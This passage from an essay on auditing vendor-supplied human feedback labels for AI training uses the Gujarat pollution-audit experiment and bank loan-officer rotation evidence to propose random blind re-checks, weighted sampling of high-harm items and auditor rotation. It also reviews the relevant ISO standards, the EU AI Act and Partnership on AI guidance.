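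The reviewers often have no more at stake than the people they review, and a reviewer paid like an annotator has the same reason to skim. Cox obtained instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. These reviewers look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work, and some post doubtful examples in Slack to ask for colleagues' opinions. They must not tell an annotator why they suspect AI, because that would help people hide it. The rule is sensible, but it leaves a wrongly suspected annotator with no way to answer the accusation.

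Adding another layer of reviewers doesn't help much if they have the same incentives as the people they review. The developer needs reviewers who gain from reporting what they find.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many polluting plants to have an outside firm measure their emissions three times a year and send the regulator a report. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Among other safeguards, an auditor could lose its certification for a false report and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the readings.

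In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

| | Usual arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays the auditor | The plant, about $480 on average | A central pool, a flat $900 |
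| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Independent re-checks of 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits did the re-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and took their own readings at the same place.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but re-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

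The reform cut that figure to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more pollution at the plants covered by the reform, so the reform hadn't simply attracted more honest auditors.

Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. This result is less solid because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator was much harsher on large violations. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% when a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

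The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, though the researchers didn't randomize its timing. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor can collect the higher fee and audit as before. Re-checks alone give an auditor only a weak reason to be honest if plants can still hire whoever is most lenient.

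A vendor that pays its own reviewers is in much the same position as a plant that pays its own auditor. A developer could look for the same warning sign, which here would be a suspicious number of batches scoring just above the pass mark. Honest audits will probably improve labels only if the developer penalizes the vendor for bad results, for example by rejecting the batch or withholding part of the fee.

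The comparison has limits. Careful people can disagree about which chatbot answer is better, whereas the concentration of particles in the air has a true value, so rechecking labels is a noisier test of an auditor. The developer also has more power than the regulator did, because it can choose the auditor itself and refuse to pay for bad work.

### Rotating the reviewers

A reviewer who has approved a team's work for months has another reason to keep quiet about bad labels, because reporting them would reveal that she missed them before.

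Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found this problem among loan officers at a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer managed the bank's relationship with a set of companies and rated their credit risk every month, from 1 (safest) to 5, so a bad rating could reflect badly on the officer who gave it. Bank policy recommended moving a company to a new officer after three years, so officers knew roughly when a successor might look at their files.

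The ratings became much more informative as that date approached. Companies rated 2 at the end of an officer's second year with them were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings of the same companies. For ratings from the end of the third year, the difference was 28 percentage points. Ratings that the bank's software calculated without the officer's judgment showed no such pattern. The officers' ratings also improved when no successor took over that year, which suggests that the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them.

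The officers' careers explain why. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. If a successor reported the bad news instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. The successor lost nothing by reporting it within her first six months, since nobody could blame her for it. Hertzberg and colleagues published the final version of the paper in 2010.

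However, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) argue in *Costs of Job Rotation* that rotation encourages shirking when information is soft, because the bank can't tell whether to blame the old loan officer or the new one for a loan that both handled. This is a serious objection because most feedback is soft information, but it has more force for long projects, such as a simulated workplace that several teams build in turn, than for comparisons. One annotator usually completes a comparison in a few minutes and one reviewer approves it, so if the vendor records who did what, nobody can blame a successor.

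Rotation also loses experience, because each new reviewer has to learn the rulebook. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A vendor could rotate reviewers between teams working under the same instructions, which would give each team a new reviewer without much retraining.

### An audit for a feedback supply chain

These findings suggest an audit that a developer could write into its contract with a vendor.

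The developer draws the sample itself at random after the vendor delivers the batch. The vendor can know that an audit will happen and how many labels it will cover, as the auditors in Gujarat did, but it can't know which labels will be checked.

The checkers then judge each item without seeing the original label. A checker who knows that the annotator chose Answer A in the ibuprofen comparison can agree in a few seconds. If she sees only the question and the two answers, she has to form her own view, or at least guess. She also needs enough time and a drug reference, or she may repeat the annotator's mistake. When the checker and annotator disagree, another expert should decide whether the label was wrong or the question was a matter of opinion.

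For every label, the vendor records who made it, who reviewed it, whether anyone changed it, which version of the instructions applied and what the time limit was. This doesn't solve the attribution problem, but it lets the developer trace a bad label back to its circumstances. If 40 annotators start getting drug questions wrong in the week the vendor halves the time limit, the shorter limit is the likely cause. If two annotators make all the mistakes, the developer should look into those two.

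The developer samples high-harm safety items more heavily than the rest. It should choose them by the subject of the conversation, not by the annotators' label, because the most dangerous mistakes are harmful answers that annotators approved, and rechecking only flagged answers would miss them.

Somebody also has to choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who depends on the vendor for work has a reason to be lenient, while one who depends on the developer may be too harsh if each failed label saves the developer money. Both companies could follow the Gujarat model by paying a fixed fee into a pool and drawing the auditor by lot from a list they agreed on beforehand. For safety labels this may not be enough, because the developer may not mind a lenient audit when the public bears most of the harm. In that case a regulator or another outsider would have to pick the auditor.

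Finally, a second body re-checks part of the auditor's work, also without seeing the auditor's answers. A university department that doesn't compete for audits could do this. Part of the auditor's fee could depend on the results of this re-check, but only for questions with a clear answer, as with annotators' bonuses.

### How many labels to check

Suppose a vendor delivers 50,000 labels at $1 each. Of these, 49,000 are ordinary comparisons, and 1,000 are safety labels on conversations that could lead to serious harm.

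For the ordinary labels, the developer wants to know how often experts agree with the annotators. If it expects a rate of a and wants a margin of error of m with 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

checks. With an expected rate of 90% and a margin of three percentage points, that is 385. The size of the batch hardly matters. A batch ten times as large would need about the same number, and one of only 1,000 labels would still need about 280.

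For the high-harm labels, an average matters less than finding any serious mistake. If a fraction f of these labels are wrong, the developer has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label with

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

checks. To catch an error rate of 2%, it needs about 150.

The whole audit therefore covers 535 labels. If the developer drew all 535 at random from the full batch, it would probably see only about 11 high-harm labels. If 20 of the 1,000 high-harm labels were wrong, the random sample would have a 19% chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 95% for the split sample.

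The developer has to weight the results afterwards, because high-harm labels make up 28% of the sample but 2% of the batch. The developer also shouldn't reject a batch over a single error, because even if only one high-harm label in 200 is wrong, the sample will contain a mistake about half the time. It makes more sense to find out what kind of mistake it was and check more conversations of that kind.

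If the second body re-checks 20% of the auditor's work, as in Gujarat, it judges 107 items. Suppose two careful experts agree on 90% of items and the pass mark is about 86.5% agreement. An auditor who guessed on half the items would agree with the re-checker only 70% of the time and would almost certainly fail. An auditor who guessed on a fifth would agree 82% of the time and would pass about one time in nine. A careful auditor would fail about one time in nine. Over five batches, both risks fall below 1%, so the developer should wait for several results before it drops an auditor.

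### Which parts are already in use

Developers and vendors publish little about how they audit labels, so some may privately do more than this table indicates.

| Part of the audit | Public evidence from labeling | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors review other contractors | Documented on OpenAI projects | Weak without independent checks, to judge by Gujarat |
| The developer's own staff assess labels | Documented in OpenAI's job advertisement | None needed |
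| Random, unannounced sampling by the buyer | Little or none | Gujarat re-checks |
| Checkers who can't see the original label | Little or none | Gujarat re-checkers took fresh readings |
| Records of annotator and instructions for each label | Little or none at this level of detail | Inferred from the rotation studies |
| Heavier sampling of high-harm items | Little or none | Inferred from the arithmetic |
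| Random assignment and pooled pay for auditors | Little or none | Gujarat |
| A second body that re-checks the auditor | Little or none | Gujarat |
| Rotation of reviewers | Little or none | The Argentine bank |

The parts of the new audit with the best evidence are mostly untested on labels. A large developer could test them cheaply by using the audit for a random half of its vendors and having the same outside experts recheck labels from both halves.

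### What standards and laws require

The main international standard on data quality for machine learning is the voluntary ISO/IEC 5259 series. Part 4 covers labeling, and other parts cover quality measures, management requirements and governance. The final draft of Part 4, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), has sections on labeling specifications, participants' roles, task assignment, quality checks and label revision. Its general principles include documentation and the health and well-being of annotators. Its list of abbreviations includes "acceptance quality limit", a factory inspection term for the worst defect rate a buyer will routinely tolerate. European standards bodies adopted Part 4 unchanged in May 2025, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

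The European Union's AI Act goes further, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires suitable "data governance and management practices" for training and testing data, which explicitly include annotation and labeling. The technical documentation listed in the Commission's *Annex 4* must describe where the data came from, how the developer selected it and how the labeling worked. These provisions don't set a maximum error rate or require an outsider to redo any labels, so a developer could satisfy them with a good description of its procedures.

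They also don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes a July 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply.

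A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system, but its developer has separate duties. Under *Annex XII*, these include telling companies that build on the model about the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it. This information is much less detailed than a record of who labeled what.

The most detailed questions about vendors come from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies. Its *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024), a draft for public comment, suggests that a developer find out how a vendor tests whether workers understand a task, how often it checks their work, and how many workers left or lost their jobs in the past year. It also recommends reviewing quality trends monthly or quarterly and adjusting productivity targets to how long tasks actually take. The nonprofit's *Transparency Template* (2024)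 covers what developers themselves should report, such as the share of workers they employ directly and whether workers can contest rejected work.

Both documents are mainly about the treatment of workers, but they are also relevant to quality, since short time limits and unclear instructions cause bad labels. However, a vendor can answer every question without proving that its answers are true. Partnership on AI's *Public Comment* form explained that the organization hadn't specified expected answers or evidence because vendors vary so much and it didn't want to set "an arbitrary ceiling". It has since finalized both documents, as its *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* announced, but still describes the supply chain as "largely opaque and unregulated".

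### Cost, confidentiality and surveillance

At $10 for each expert judgment, the example audit and its re-check would cost $6,420, or about 13% of the price of the batch. Auditing a batch of 500,000 labels would cost about the same, but that would be just over 1% of its price. Because audits take a larger share of the price of small batches, a developer should pool several from the same vendor and audit them together. The method also suits short judgments better than long ones. Checking a rubric properly can take nearly as long as writing it, so checking 385 of them would be impractical.

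Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. No one has a comparable estimate for auditing labels. The audit is easiest to justify for high-harm safety labels, where the 150 checks cost only $1,500.

Auditors also have to see the material, which may include unreleased model answers and users' private conversations. The leaks at Scale and Mercor give developers good reason to worry about this. Sampling limits the exposure to about 1% of the batch for the auditor and about 0.2% for the re-checker. The developer can also remove names from the conversations and have the auditor work on the developer's computers. According to Cox, hundreds of contractors already read real ChatGPT users' prompts for OpenAI, so a few more readers under stricter rules would add little risk.

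The bigger worry for annotators is surveillance. Partnership on AI's draft includes questions about whether vendors track keystrokes and whether they clearly tell workers what data they collect. The audit tests labels by having an expert judge the same comparisons, so it doesn't need keystrokes or screenshots. The developer doesn't need annotators' names either, because the vendor can give each annotator a code and keep the list that links codes to people.

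Even if the records are coded, a vendor could harm annotators by using the audit to rank them. As with the holdback, the sample would include too few of each annotator's labels for a fair test. The contract should therefore forbid dismissals based on the audit alone and let annotators see and contest any label that counts against them.
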